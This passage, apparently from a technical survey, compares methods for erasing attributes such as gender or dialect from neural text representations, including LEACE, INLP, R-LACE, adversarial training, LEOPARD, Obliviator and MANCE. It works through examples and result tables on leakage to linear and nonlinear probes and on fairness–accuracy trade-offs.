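These results surprised Ravfogel and colleagues, because the 2020 INLP paper had shown that many orthogonal classifiers can each separate words by gender, which suggested that gender was spread over many directions. The theorem in *LEACE* later explained why removing one direction is enough for an attribute with two values, since the two group averages differ along only one direction.

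### How small can the edit be?

*LEACE* used frozen BERT and the biographies again to compare how much each method had to change the vectors. It plotted the accuracy of a gender probe against the mean squared distance between the original and edited vectors. LEACE was the only method that reached random accuracy with a small edit. R-LACE came close, and INLP did not. LEACE was also about a hundred times faster because it does not need gradient descent.

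R-LACE probably remains at a disadvantage because its step-by-step search may end slightly away from the exact difference between the averages, and because it can only use orthogonal projections.

A profession classifier, a logistic regression on the same vectors, had an accuracy of 79.3% on the original vectors and 77.3% on the edited ones. The TPR gap fell from 0.198 to 0.084, and the correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392. Refitting the classifier on the edited vectors raised accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap also rose to 0.158, so most of the improvement in fairness disappeared.

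The rise is consistent with the guarantee, because a linear probe for gender trained on all professions together still fails on these vectors. Within a profession, however, the vectors of women and men can still differ, and the refitted profession classifier can use those differences. The 0.084 therefore applies only if the profession classifier is not refitted. The experiment has no adversarial baseline, so it helps compare projection methods with each other but not with adversarial training.

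Pont and Garth's results suggest that the differences between projection methods matter less when gender and the task are hard to separate. They compared methods with linear leakage below 10% on worst-group accuracy, the accuracy for the combination of task label and gender that the classifier handles worst. On their biographies task, it was 78.8% before erasure and 59.5% after INLP, LEACE or R-LACE.

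The exact edit did no better than the crude one here, and all three edits hurt task performance. When Pont and Garth trained a transformation that separated profession from gender before applying LEACE, worst-group accuracy was 81.6%. They note that vectors may encode the task and the unwanted concept with shared information, in which case removing the concept also hurts task performance.

### A linear probe with extra information

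A linear probe that receives information besides the vector can still predict the attribute better than chance after a perfect linear edit. He and colleagues tested this on chest X-rays, aiming to hide whether a patient had a chest tube. In one test, they fitted LEACE on the same RAD-DINO vectors that the attacker would receive, so its guarantee held exactly. RAD-DINO is an image model for X-rays. A logistic regression that also received the diagnosis still reached AUROCs of 0.564 and 0.530 within the two diagnostic groups, where 0.5 is guessing. The task-conditional version of LEACE lowered these to 0.502 and 0.483, almost completely closing the gap.

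The conditional version's advantage over ordinary LEACE depended on having enough data to fit the edit. When He and colleagues fitted the edit on one set of patients and tested it on another, the logistic regression recovered the attribute better after the conditional version than after ordinary LEACE among patients without a collapsed lung, with an AUROC of 0.651 compared with 0.608. They trace this to the small number of patients in that group who had a tube. The method had to estimate a direction in 768 dimensions from about 100 of them, and removing a badly estimated direction leaves part of the real one in the representation.

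## Can a nonlinear probe still read the attribute?

A logistic regression learns nothing about gender from vectors edited with LEACE, but a neural network might. Adversarial training seems better suited to preventing this, because its adversary can be a neural network, while a linear projection gives no guarantee against nonlinear probes. This advantage still has to be tested with a newly trained nonlinear probe. Neither approach has a good record so far. A linear probe could still recover gender from BERT encoders trained against an MLP adversary, and a small network can often recover it from projected vectors.

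A nonlinear probe can still read gender from GloVe word vectors after linear projection. In Ravfogel and colleagues' 2020 experiment, a linear classifier separated male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after it, but a neural network with one hidden layer still scored 85.0% on the projected vectors. In the 2022 experiment, nonlinear probes still scored above 90% after R-LACE had removed one dimension. INLP had removed about 35 of the 300 dimensions, so removing many more linear directions gave little extra protection against nonlinear probes.

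### Equal averages, separate groups

Suppose half the women have the vector (1, 1) and half have (−1, −1), while half the men have (1, −1) and half have (−1, 1). Both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE leaves the vectors unchanged, and a logistic regression does no better than a constant guess. But the two coordinates have the same sign for every woman and opposite signs for every man, so a nonlinear probe can still tell the groups apart.

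A network with two hidden units can use this. One unit outputs x₁ + x₂ when the sum is positive and 0 otherwise, and the other does the same for −(x₁ + x₂). The two outputs add up to 2 for every woman and 0 for every man. Real vectors are messier, but equalising the averages still doesn't change the shape of each group, which a nonlinear probe can read.

Projection can also introduce new structure. *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?* found that examples in the transformed data tend to lie near examples with the opposite label. For example, if an edit has made the average representations of women and men exactly equal, leaving out one woman moves the women's average slightly away from her, while the men's average stays the same. A classifier that assigns her to the group with the nearer average therefore labels her a man. Everyone else is also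 assigned to the wrong group when left out in turn.

Consistently wrong predictions of the attribute are as informative as correct ones. The paper showed that an anti-clustering method, which divides data into groups that are as similar to each other as possible, can sometimes reconstruct the original labels. The pattern comes from fitting the projection to the training vectors, so new inputs do not have it. Publishing the edited training set therefore carries a risk of revealing the labels that editing only new inputs does not.

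### Leakage through the model's outputs

The same example shows how a linear final layer can leak a concept that no linear classifier can read from the vectors. Suppose the layer gives three professions the scores x₁ + x₂, 0 and −(x₁ + x₂). The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. For a man, all three scores are 0, so each profession gets 33%. For a woman, the first and third scores are 2 and −2, in either order, so the second profession gets 1 / (e² + 1 + e⁻²), or 12%. A linear classifier given only these probabilities can therefore tell women from men by the second profession's probability.

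This method fails with two professions. If the scores are x₁ + x₂ and 0, half the women get a probability of 88% for the first profession and half get 12%. Their average is 50%, the same as the men's, so a linear classifier trained on the probabilities learns nothing about gender.

*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* proves a general version of both results. Under certain assumptions, a binary classifier's output cannot reveal a linearly guarded concept, but one can construct a multiclass classifier whose output does. This does not show that a profession classifier trained in the ordinary way would reveal gender, but a company that publishes class probabilities for 28 professions cannot rely on LEACE's theorem to keep gender out of them.

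### Erasing in a kernel's feature space

One remedy is to run a linear eraser on richer features. In the example, the product x₁x₂ is 1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so an eraser that works on products of coordinates can find and remove the difference. Kernel methods do this without computing the features explicitly. A kernel is a function that computes how similar two vectors would be if they were expanded into a long, possibly infinite, list of features.

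*Adversarial Concept Erasure in Kernel Space* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) applies the R-LACE game in a kernel space. The resulting edit prevented classifiers that used the same kernel from recovering the attribute, but this protection did not transfer to other nonlinear classifiers. kSAL, Shao and colleagues' kernelised version of spectral removal, has the same weakness.

A nonlinear probe can sometimes read the attribute even when both groups have the same mean and variance. Suppose each person is represented by one number. Women have the value 1 or −1 with equal probability, while three quarters of the men have 0, an eighth have 2 and an eighth have −2. Both groups have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, so an eraser that works on the value and its square has nothing to remove. But the average fourth power is 1 for women and 4 for men, and checking whether the value is 1 or −1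 always identifies the group correctly.

Even a probe that uses the same kernel can recover the attribute after the edit. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) points out that a linear edit in the kernel's feature space stops only probes that are linear in that space. The edit would guarantee full independence from the attribute only if the features were roughly normally distributed.

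### Spreading the groups out, or making them match

Several nonlinear erasers are designed to make the whole distribution of vectors the same for each group, and most of them do not use a trained adversary.

FaRM, which Somnath Basu Roy Chowdhury and Snigdha Chaturvedi introduced in 2022, passes the frozen vectors through a small network. Its training objective comes from rate-distortion theory and uses the number of bits needed to describe a set of vectors to a given precision, which rises as the vectors spread out. FaRM spreads out the vectors that share a label, so that the vectors for women, for example, no longer occupy a region of their own. KRaM (2023) is a kernel version of the same idea.

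Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) object in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that such a network is an invertible function, and that training only pushes it towards being non-invertible. An invertible edit hides information without destroying it. Simai and colleagues measured this for MiMiC, an edit that equalises the groups' averages and covariances, using vectors from the language model Qwen2.5-7B with toxicity as the concept. New probes detected toxicity in the edited vectors 71.3% of the time. After the researchers inverted the edit, probes scored 84.9%, close to the 86.8% on untouched vectors. An attacker who knows which edit was used can do the same.

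Saillenfest and Lemberger's own method, LEOPARD, is an orthogonal projection, which nobody can invert. It looks for the projection that makes the groups' distributions match, using a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

MMD² = average similarity between two women + average similarity between two men − 2 × average similarity between a woman and a man

The similarity of two vectors is exp(−distance² / 2σ²), where σ sets how close they must be to count as similar. With this kernel, the MMD of two distributions is zero only if they are identical. In the four-point example, the sum x₁ + x₂ is 2 or −2 for women and 0 for men. With σ = 2, the measure is 0.57 + 1 − 2 × 0.61 = 0.35, although the group averages are equal. If a projection keeps only x₁, both groups have the values 1 and −1 equally often and the measure is zero. So a projection can sometimes prevent nonlinear probes from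 reading the attribute too, by removing a direction along which the group averages are equal.

The user chooses how many dimensions to keep. Minimising the MMD by gradient descent does not guarantee that the averages match exactly, so a second version, cascaded LEOPARD, first applies an orthogonal version of LEACE.

On GloVe vectors, the method repaired most of the damage described above. After cascaded LEOPARD reduced the vectors from 300 dimensions to 125, an MLP could distinguish male-biased from female-biased words with only 51.8% accuracy. Agreement with human judgements of word similarity fell from 0.70 to 0.64, whereas it fell to 0.57 with FaRM and 0.58 with KRaM. Without the LEACE step, the MLP still reached 57.3% accuracy after a reduction to 75 dimensions, and agreement fell to 0.45.

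The biographies and tweets were harder. The table gives Saillenfest and Lemberger's results for frozen BERT on the biographies and for a DeepMoji encoder fine-tuned for sentiment on balanced tweets. They reimplemented FaRM and KRaM. The probe is scikit-learn's MLP, which has one hidden layer of 100 units by default.

| Eraser | Gender (biographies) | Profession | Race (tweets) | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
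| None | 99.4% | 80.0% | 88.0% | 75.8% |
| FaRM | 58.8% | 55.6% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| KRaM | 56.4% | 51.4% | 53.7% | 73.9% |
| LEOPARD, 10 or 15 dimensions kept | 58.8% | 53.4% | 56.8% | 67.4% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 50 or 15 kept | 54.1% | 54.1% | 57.2% | 70.2% |
| Cascaded LEOPARD, 150 kept | 55.9% | 65.5% | – | – |
| Majority baseline | 53.5% | – | 50% | – |

On the biographies, every method that brought the probe's accuracy near the baseline lost much of the profession accuracy. LEOPARD had the best balance, but it had to discard more than three quarters of BERT's 768 dimensions, whereas LEACE removes one. On the tweets, FaRM and KRaM hid the attribute better than LEOPARD and kept more task accuracy. Saillenfest and Lemberger attribute this to the limits of a linear edit, which can only delete directions and cannot reshape the space nonlinearly.

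### An adversary with a formula

Obliviator, the method of Akbari and colleagues, returns to the adversarial game without training an adversary. The adversary is the function of the edited vector that covaries most strongly with gender, and the eraser changes the vector to make that function useless. If the adversary is limited to smooth functions from a kernel's feature space, the best one has a closed-form solution. The eraser therefore always faces the strongest adversary of that class, whereas in the 2022 BERT experiment the adversary could lag behind the encoder.

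The total strength of all such functions is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC). With suitable kernels it is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent. Obliviator works in rounds:

1. A small network transforms the vectors. Its loss rewards low HSIC with the concept and high HSIC with the things worth keeping, which are the original vectors, the vectors from the previous round and, if available, the task labels.
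2. An eigenvalue problem then selects functions of the new vectors that have no covariance with the concept and as much as possible with the things worth keeping. The outputs of these functions are the input to the next round.

Akbari and colleagues attacked every method with ten probes and reported the highest accuracy. Three were MLPs with two hidden layers of 128 units, and seven were support vector machines with a Gaussian kernel and different settings. Obliviator reached chance on the biographies and on two sets of tweets, one labelled for sentiment and one for whether the tweet mentions another user. With frozen BERT, the best of the other methods left 8 points of leakage on the biographies, 9 on the sentiment tweets and 12 on the mention tweets. (The sentiment tweets in this experiment are 63% Standard American English, so chance is 63% there.)

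These figures cast doubt on the table above. With the scikit-learn MLP, KRaM left only 2.9 points of leakage on the biographies, but against the ten stronger probes, KRaM and every other baseline left at least 8 points. The weaker probe is a likely reason for the difference, though some of it may come from how each team trained KRaM.

The same comparison includes AdS, the adversarially fine-tuned encoder from *Adversarial Scrubbing of Demographic Information for Text Classification*. Recent studies often leave out this kind of encoder. With fine-tuned BERT, the best method other than Obliviator still left 14 points of leakage on the biographies, 13 on the sentiment tweets and 12 on the mention tweets, so AdS left at least that much. In theory, AdS is guaranteed to converge without leakage under certain conditions, but it still leaked in this test.

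Obliviator preserved sentiment less well when race and sentiment were correlated in the data. Akbari and colleagues applied it to DeepMoji vectors without giving it sentiment labels, and reduced race accuracy to 55% at different degrees of skew. With balanced tweets, sentiment accuracy fell only from 75.4% to 74.5%. When 80% of the happy tweets were in African-American English, it fell from 72.4% to 57.8%. Akbari and colleagues argue that a skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly the vectors depend on race, so Obliviator removes sentiment along with race.

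### When the probe fails for the wrong reason

One of their side experiments affects how to read every figure in this section. They trained a single network with four hidden layers to erase gender from the biographies in one pass instead of repeated rounds. The MLP probes then scored no better than chance, which many papers would report as complete erasure, but a support vector machine predicted gender correctly from the same vectors about 80% of the time. When the researchers compressed the vectors with the second step of their method and retrained the MLPs, they did about as well as the support vector machine. The MLPs had failed at first only because the original vectors were hard to train on.

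The usual way to check whether an adversary has missed the attribute is to train a new probe, but a nonlinear probe can miss it too. Akbari and colleagues therefore also check whether a probe can fit its own training data. As Obliviator proceeds, even an MLP with five hidden layers falls to near-chance accuracy on the examples it was trained on. This is better evidence of erasure than a low test score, because a flexible network can usually memorise its training examples if their representations differ at all.

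### An autoencoder in place of an adversary

Simai and colleagues (October 2026) also use HSIC to remove the concept but argue that Obliviator wrongly uses it to preserve everything else. For example, multiplying every vector by a small number loses no information but can push HSIC with the original vectors towards zero. A high HSIC therefore reflects both how much information the vectors retain and how well they suit the kernel.

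One method trains an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then rebuild it. The encoder turns the BERT vector into a code of 512 numbers, and the decoder is trained to rebuild the original vector from that code and the person's gender. Because the decoder receives gender separately, the code does not need to contain it, and an HSIC penalty penalizes statistical dependence between the code and gender. The encoder does not take gender as input, so it can process people whose gender is not recorded.

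The probe was an MLP with five hidden layers of 128 units, trained three times, with the best score counting as the leakage. On the biographies with frozen BERT, all three versions in this comparison brought gender accuracy to around 56%:

| Eraser | Profession labels used in erasure | Profession accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Obliviator | No | about 56% |
| Obliviator | Yes | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues' autoencoder | No | about 74% |

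With vectors from DeepSeek-LLM-7B, a larger model, the autoencoder kept 76.3% profession accuracy at 57% gender accuracy. On the mention tweets it matched the version of Obliviator that used task labels, and on the sentiment tweets it kept more accuracy at low leakage.

The margin on the biographies is large, but the protocol somewhat overstates it. For each method, the researchers trained five versions with different random seeds and reported the one with the best trade-off between utility and leakage. They also used only MLP probes for these comparisons, although Akbari and colleagues had shown that MLPs can miss information that a support vector machine finds.

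The paper proves that if the decoder's reconstruction is perfect and the code is independent of the concept, no other independent code retains more information about the original vector. The proof covers that ideal end point, which the researchers say training is not guaranteed to reach. It also assumes that the rest of the vector's content is independent of the concept, which is false for the biographies because profession depends on gender.

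One experiment used synthetic vectors generated from three hidden numbers and a concept with four values, and made the concept depend increasingly on the first number. An MLP probe predicted the concept at near-chance accuracy at every level of dependence. As the dependence grew, the resulting representation lost more of the first number but kept the other two almost completely. This is encouraging, but the vectors had only 16 dimensions and a known structure, so it is weak evidence of how BERT would behave.

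### Editing the vectors against a retrained adversary

Two other methods are most similar to adversarial training. One is iterative gradient-based projection (IGBP; Iskander et al., 2023), which trains a nonlinear probe on the frozen vectors, moves each vector to the probe's decision boundary, where the probe cannot distinguish the groups, and then repeats the process with a new probe. It resembles INLP, but with a curved boundary instead of a flat one.

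Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, restrict where the vectors may go. Two of them had exposed the leakage in adversarially trained encoders eight years earlier. They assume that the vectors a model produces for real text lie near a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the full space. An edit that leaves this surface is more likely to damage other information, so the method keeps its edits close to it:

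1. Train an MLP to predict the concept, and retrain it from scratch every eight rounds.
2. For each vector, compute the gradient of the MLP's prediction, which is the direction that would change the prediction fastest.
3. Find the vector's nearest neighbours among the original, unedited vectors, and work out the main directions in which they vary. Keep only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions.
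4. Reduce the vector's component along the resulting direction, moving it no further than a set fraction of the average distance to its neighbours.

This method applies gradient reversal to the vectors instead of the encoder's weights. Elazar and Goldberg found that restarting the adversary did not help when the encoder was also learning. Here, only the vectors change between restarts, in small steps. The strongest version, MANCE++, first applies LEACE and then a projection that reduces the difference between the groups' covariances.

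The text experiments covered 13 language models with between 0.5 and 27 billion parameters and three concepts: gender in the biographies, sycophancy and safety. (With 80 tests on face photographs, this makes 119 settings.) Each setting had a second label that the edit should preserve, such as profession. For every method, Avitan and colleagues chose the point in the editing process with the least leakage that had lowered accuracy on the second label by no more than a fixed amount. The probe was an MLP with a hidden size of 128. With a limit of 3 points, the average leakage was:

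| Eraser | Average leakage (points) | Settings within the limit, of 39 |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.6 | 39 |
| INLP | 13.8 | 39 |
| IGBP | 9.4 | 38 |
| Obliviator | 4.0 | 39 |
| MANCE++ without the surface constraint | 9.8 | 30 |
| MANCE++ | 0.0 | 37 |

The first two rows extend the GloVe result to current models, where a small network still recovers a good deal of the attribute after linear erasure. The comparison with the unconstrained version supports the view that staying near the surface helps. On gender, with a limit of 5 points, MANCE++ came within half a point of chance on 12 of the 13 models, while Obliviator did so on none.

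There are several reasons to be cautious about the zero. The probe that measures leakage is the same kind of network as the adversary that guides the edits, so the test is weak evidence about what a support vector machine or a random forest could recover. The eraser and the probes had 7,200 training examples per setting, compared with about 256,000 biographies in the standard split, and a probe finds less when it has little data. Avitan and colleagues also measured leakage on the test data and used that measurement to pick the best editing step, which favours every iterative method. The paper's results for its main rival, Obliviator, are also inconsistent. Obliviator is within the limit in all 39 settings in the results above, but another table has it within the limit in only 13, with no leakage in any of them.

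In the biographies, occupation alone predicts gender about 62% of the time, so a probe for gender should score noticeably above 53.5% on a vector that keeps most of the information about profession. If gender accuracy is at or near chance while profession accuracy is almost undamaged, either the edit blurred specifically the professions with lopsided gender ratios, or the probe missed information it could have used. The headline figures in the MANCE++ and autoencoder papers don't show which of these happened.

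### What perfect erasure can keep

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) uses information theory to derive how much of a vector's information can be kept when all information about the concept must be removed. The upper limit, which Simai and colleagues also derive, is the information in the vector that remains once the concept is known.

Suppose again that there are equal numbers of women and men, that 80% of the women are nurses and 80% of the men are surgeons, and that a vector records only gender and profession. Profession carries one bit of information on its own, but only 0.72 bits once gender is known, because gender usually predicts it. An edit that removes gender completely can keep at most 0.72 bits, so it must lose some of the information about profession.

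An edit can also reach the ceiling and still be useless for the task. Suppose we replace each vector with a 1 for female nurses and male surgeons and a 0 for everyone else. This number is independent of gender, since 80% of women and 80% of men get a 1, and it keeps the full 0.72 bits. But half the people with a 1 are nurses and half are surgeons, so it reveals nothing about profession. It still meets the conditions of Simai and colleagues' theorem, because a decoder that is also given the gender can reconstruct the profession exactly. The theorem guarantees that the edit keeps as much information as possible, but not that this information is useful for a given task. The trained autoencoder evidently avoided this problem, since its profession accuracy is 74%.

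These limits apply even to an ideal eraser, and *LEACE* conjectures that finding one is intractable in general. The newer methods avoid this difficulty by assuming that the vectors do not encode the concept in too irregular a way. Akbari and colleagues explicitly assume that any dependence between the vectors and the concept has a smooth structure. They need this assumption because, in a finite sample, even unrelated variables can appear dependent under a sufficiently jagged function. As a result, the eraser could miss a concept encoded in a jagged way, and the probes would probably miss it too.

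## What removal costs in accuracy and buys in fairness

A classifier affects people only through its decisions, and the ranking of the two approaches can reverse when researchers compare those decisions instead of probing the vectors. The clearest example is the tweet experiment described earlier, in which Han and colleagues (2021) kept DeepMoji frozen, trained a sentiment classifier on tweets with the 80% skew and tested it on balanced ones.

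The standard model added two trainable layers of 300 units, without debiasing. The adversarial models trained the same layers against one adversary, a plain ensemble of three, or the diverse adversaries described earlier. The table gives averages over ten runs, in per cent. The last two columns show the accuracy of a linear probe for race, where guessing gives 50%.

| Method | Accuracy | TPR gap | TNR gap | Race from hidden vector | Race from output |
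|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 71.6 | 31.8 | 48.4 | 85.6 | 70.1 |
| INLP | 68.5 | 25.1 | 40.7 | 66.6 | 66.2 |
| Single adversary | 74.3 | 13.0 | 28.6 | 84.3 | 61.5 |
| Three plain adversaries | 74.1 | 12.0 | 31.8 | 85.3 | 63.2 |
| Diverse adversaries | 74.5 | 8.4 | 24.7 | 84.5 | 61.1 |

Adversarial training raised accuracy by about three points and cut the TPR gap by up to three quarters, while INLP lowered accuracy by three points and cut the gap by a fifth. INLP left less of the attribute in the hidden vector. A probe's accuracy was about 18 points lower after INLP than after adversarial training, but at 66.6% it was still far above chance. The 0.3-point difference in accuracy between the single and the diverse adversaries is within the variation between runs.

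### Why accuracy can rise

The model predicts sentiment better after losing dialect information because the test set has four equally large groups. Two follow the training pattern (happy tweets in African-American English and sad ones in Standard American English), and two reverse it. A model that relies on dialect does well on the first two groups and badly on the other two.

The published figures allow an estimate of each model's accuracy on each pair. If the gaps always favour the typical tweets, accuracy on them exceeds accuracy on the reversed ones by the average of the TPR and TNR gaps, and overall accuracy lies halfway between the two. For the standard model, the average gap is 40.1 points, so accuracy was about 92% on typical tweets (71.6 + 20.1) and 52% on reversed ones (71.6 − 20.1). The last column gives each model's estimated accuracy on a test set with the same 80% skew as the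 training data.

| Method | Typical tweets | Reversed tweets | Balanced test | Skewed test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 91.6 | 51.5 | 71.6 | 83.6 |
| INLP | 85.0 | 52.1 | 68.5 | 78.4 |
| Single adversary | 84.6 | 63.9 | 74.3 | 80.5 |
| Diverse adversaries | 82.8 | 66.2 | 74.5 | 79.5 |

With the diverse adversaries, accuracy fell about 9 points on typical tweets and rose about 15 on reversed ones, so it rose overall on a balanced test, which weights the two equally. With INLP, accuracy fell nearly 7 points on typical tweets and barely rose on reversed ones, which means that most of what INLP removed was useful for sentiment.

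On skewed test data, every method would score below the standard model, and adversarial training's advantage over INLP would shrink from about 6 points to between 1 and 2. Adversarial training may therefore improve both accuracy and fairness if the correlation in the training data disappears where the classifier is used, but it would reduce accuracy in exchange for fairness if the correlation persists.

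### INLP's own tweet experiment

INLP lowered accuracy more in the 2020 tweet experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues than in the 2021 comparison, but it also reduced the TPR gap much more. At the 80% skew, accuracy fell from 84% to 67% and the gap from 0.45 to 0.15. At skews of 50%, 60% and 70%, the gap fell from 0.19 to 0.16, from 0.29 to 0.22 and from 0.38 to 0.24.

Ravfogel and colleagues' test tweets were probably skewed too. The 2021 figures support this, since the standard model's estimated score on a skewed test is 83.6%, almost exactly the 84% they report.

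If the test set had the same skew as the training data, and the gap for sad tweets was about as large as the gap for happy ones, the same arithmetic gives the untreated model an accuracy of 93% on typical tweets and 48% on reversed ones. After INLP, the figures are 70% and 55%. On balanced data, accuracy would then have dropped from about 70% to 62%. This 8-point loss is about half the 17-point loss on the test set, and it matches the earlier estimate of how much INLP damaged sentiment prediction.

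The accuracy loss also depends on how many rounds of INLP are run, which the user can choose. Ravfogel and colleagues call their own number somewhat arbitrary, and an appendix plots accuracy and the gap against the number of rounds for the 80% skew. Accuracy hardly changed during the first 180 rounds, while the gap shrank greatly. After that, both fell faster.

Projection can raise accuracy even when the test set is not balanced. On the biographies, INLP raised profession accuracy from 78.2% to 80.1% when word counts represented the text, and the TPR gap fell from 0.203 to 0.124. Accuracy fell from 78.1% to 73.0% with averaged word vectors and from 80.9% to 75.2% with frozen BERT, and the gap roughly halved in both cases.

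### How even was the 2021 contest?

The 2021 experiment varies the final classifier as well as the method of removing race. The standard and adversarial models are neural networks trained by gradient descent, while the INLP pipeline predicts sentiment with a linear support vector machine. Some of INLP's three-point loss could come from the change of classifier. A support vector machine on the unedited vectors would have separated the two effects, but Han and colleagues do not report one.

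With the encoder frozen, adversarial training had an advantage on accuracy because it could adjust two layers and the output layer together, whereas INLP could only delete directions from vectors that were already fixed. Adversarial training was at a disadvantage on leakage because it could not change DeepMoji's own vectors, from which race can already be predicted.

Tuning also favoured the adversaries. Han and colleagues tuned the number of adversaries, the weight on the difference loss (from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁴) and λ. They do not describe tuning the number of INLP rounds, which controls INLP's trade-off between accuracy and fairness as λ does for the adversaries.

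Adversarial training could improve both accuracy and the gap on the development data, so they chose the most accurate model, which had a λ of about 0.8. They do not report the mix of those data, but the development tweets were probably balanced, like the test tweets. By the estimates above, a single adversary lowers accuracy by about 3 points on skewed tweets, so the most accurate model on a skewed development set would have had a λ near zero. A developer who has only skewed data would have to build a balanced sample before choosing λ this way.

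### The same comparison with both methods tuned

The 2022 paper by Han and colleagues removes part of this unfairness. They varied λ from 0.001 to 1,000 for the adversaries and the number of rounds for INLP. For each method, they chose the model with the smallest gap on development data among those that lost no more than 5% of accuracy. They also included FairBatch, which changes how often each group is sampled during training rather than removing anything from the vectors.

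This experiment divides the biographies into four groups by gender and whether the person lives in a wealthy country. The gap is the sum of each group's distance from the overall true positive rate, so it is larger than the biography gaps quoted in earlier sections. The figures are averages over five runs, except for INLP, which was run only once.

| Method | Tweets: accuracy | Tweets: gap | Biographies: accuracy | Biographies: gap |
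|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 | 38.8 | 81.5 | 44.5 |
| INLP | 70.9 | 14.6 | 80.4 | 40.6 |
| Single adversary | 68.1 | 7.1 | 77.2 | 38.0 |
| Diverse adversaries | 71.9 | 5.3 | 78.1 | 37.4 |
| Diverse adversaries given the task label | 72.4 | 4.1 | 77.5 | 36.3 |
| FairBatch | 74.2 | 9.5 | 80.6 | 38.2 |

Tuning reduced INLP's gap on the tweets from 33.8 in the 2021 experiment to 14.6 here, and also raised its accuracy. The gap is the root mean square of the TPR and TNR gaps. The diverse adversaries still had a smaller gap and higher accuracy. INLP reached a gap of 8.7 only with a 10% allowance, and its accuracy then fell to 61.9%.

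The single adversary's accuracy on the tweets had a standard deviation of 10.1 points, which is what four runs near 72.6% and one run at chance would produce. A run at chance has a gap of zero, so it would lower the average gap and make the method look fairer than it was. If that is what happened, the four successful runs had an average gap of about 9 points, much closer to FairBatch's.

On the biographies, where the test data have the same imbalances as the training data, none of the methods raised accuracy. INLP lost 1.1 points of accuracy and reduced the gap by 3.9, while the diverse adversaries lost 3.4 points and reduced it by 7.1. INLP therefore lost less accuracy for each point of gap reduction, but raising the allowed accuracy loss to 10% didn't improve its result, because the same model was still its best. With the larger allowance, the diverse adversaries reached a gap of 31.2 at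 73.4% accuracy. FairBatch had higher accuracy and a smaller gap than INLP.

*Balancing out Bias* (Han, Baldwin and Cohn, 2021) is a less independent check, because its tweet results almost certainly come from the same runs as the first table of this section. It reports a single gap for each method: 33.8 for INLP, 22.2 for one adversary and 18.5 for the diverse adversaries. These are the root mean squares of the TPR and TNR gaps in that table, and the accuracies match too. The earlier figures give a gap of 41.0 for the standard model, so INLP reduced it by about 7 points. *Balancing out Bias* gives 31.0 for the standard model, which makes it look as if INLP made the classifier less fair.

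The new finding in that paper is that a simpler method works about as well as a single adversary. Han and colleagues discarded training tweets until dialect and sentiment were unrelated, then trained an ordinary classifier on the rest. Its accuracy was 74.0% and its gap 21.5, compared with 74.3% and 22.2 for the single adversary. This supports the explanation above for why accuracy rises, because the correlation in the training data caused the problem and either method can break its influence.

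The biography results in that paper, with gender as the only attribute, show how far INLP's outcome depends on its settings:

| Frozen BERT, biographies | Profession accuracy | TPR gap (root mean square) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 82.3 | 16.0 |
| INLP | 70.5 | 6.7 |
| Single adversary | 81.1 | 12.7 |
| Diverse adversaries | 81.1 | 12.6 |
| Balanced training data | 79.4 | 9.7 |

Here INLP has the smallest gap and by far the largest loss of accuracy, the reverse of its position in the 2022 results. The diverse adversaries do no better than a single one. Han and colleagues used the original papers' settings for INLP and the diverse adversaries, but they note in their limitations section that both methods did better in FairLib with a larger tuning budget. FairLib is a library the same group released in 2022 for running debiasing methods in a single framework. None of these comparisons fine-tuned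 the encoder, so they show what adversarial training achieves in the last few layers of a network.

### Does less leakage mean a smaller gap?

On the tweet dataset that Han and colleagues used in 2021, leakage from the sentiment classifier's output measures nearly the same thing as the TPR and TNR gaps. Suppose someone guesses that a tweet is in African-American English whenever the model labels it happy. On balanced data, this guess is right with probability 50% plus a quarter of the sum of the two gaps. For the standard model that is 50 + (31.8 + 48.4) / 4, or 70.1%, which is also what Han and colleagues' probe scored on the output. The formula gives 66.5% for INLP, where the probe scored 66.2%, and 58.3% for the diverse adversaries, where the probe scored 61.1%.

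Lower leakage from the hidden vector, however, did not mean a smaller TPR gap. The diverse adversaries barely changed the probe's accuracy, which was 84.5%, but reduced the TPR gap from 31.8 to 8.4 points. INLP removed much more race information from the vector but left a gap three times as large as the adversaries did. DeepMoji with no sentiment training had the highest leakage, 92.1%, but its TPR gap was only 0.5 points when Han and colleagues merged its 64 emoji into happy and sad. Its TNR gap was 18.0 points, though, and its accuracy was 61.4%.

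This can happen because the output layer may put no weight on the directions that encode race. Adversarial training seems to have moved the network partway towards this.

The race information is still in the vector in linear form, however, so an engineer who later retrains the output layer on skewed tweets might bring the gap back. Han and colleagues did not test this, but refitting nearly doubled the gap in the LEACE-edited biographies described earlier.

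Removing all gender information can also create a TPR gap. Suppose 80 of 100 women are nurses and 20 are surgeons, and the proportions are reversed for 100 men. A perfect classifier recognises every nurse and every surgeon, so its TPR gap is zero, but its output predicts gender correctly 80% of the time. To hide gender completely, the classifier must label equal numbers of women and men as nurses, for example 50 of each. At best, it then recognises 50 of the 80 female nurses and all 20 male nurses. The TPR gap for nurses rises to 37.5 percentage points, and accuracy falls from 100% to 70%.

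This is a known conflict between two definitions of fairness. Demographic parity requires a classifier to give each group the same share of positive decisions. Equal opportunity requires it to accept qualified members of each group at the same rate, which is what the TPR gap measures. In 2022 Han and colleagues pointed out that an ordinary adversary, which isn't given the task label, pushes towards demographic parity, although most researchers who use one care about equal opportunity. They give the example of a hirer who accepts the same share of two groups, but picks carefully from one and at random from the other. This satisfies demographic parity, but more of the people hired from the second group are unsuitable.

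An adversary with access to the task label is meant to remove only the attribute information that the label does not already explain. INLP fits each classifier within one profession for the same reason.

### Projections that use the task label

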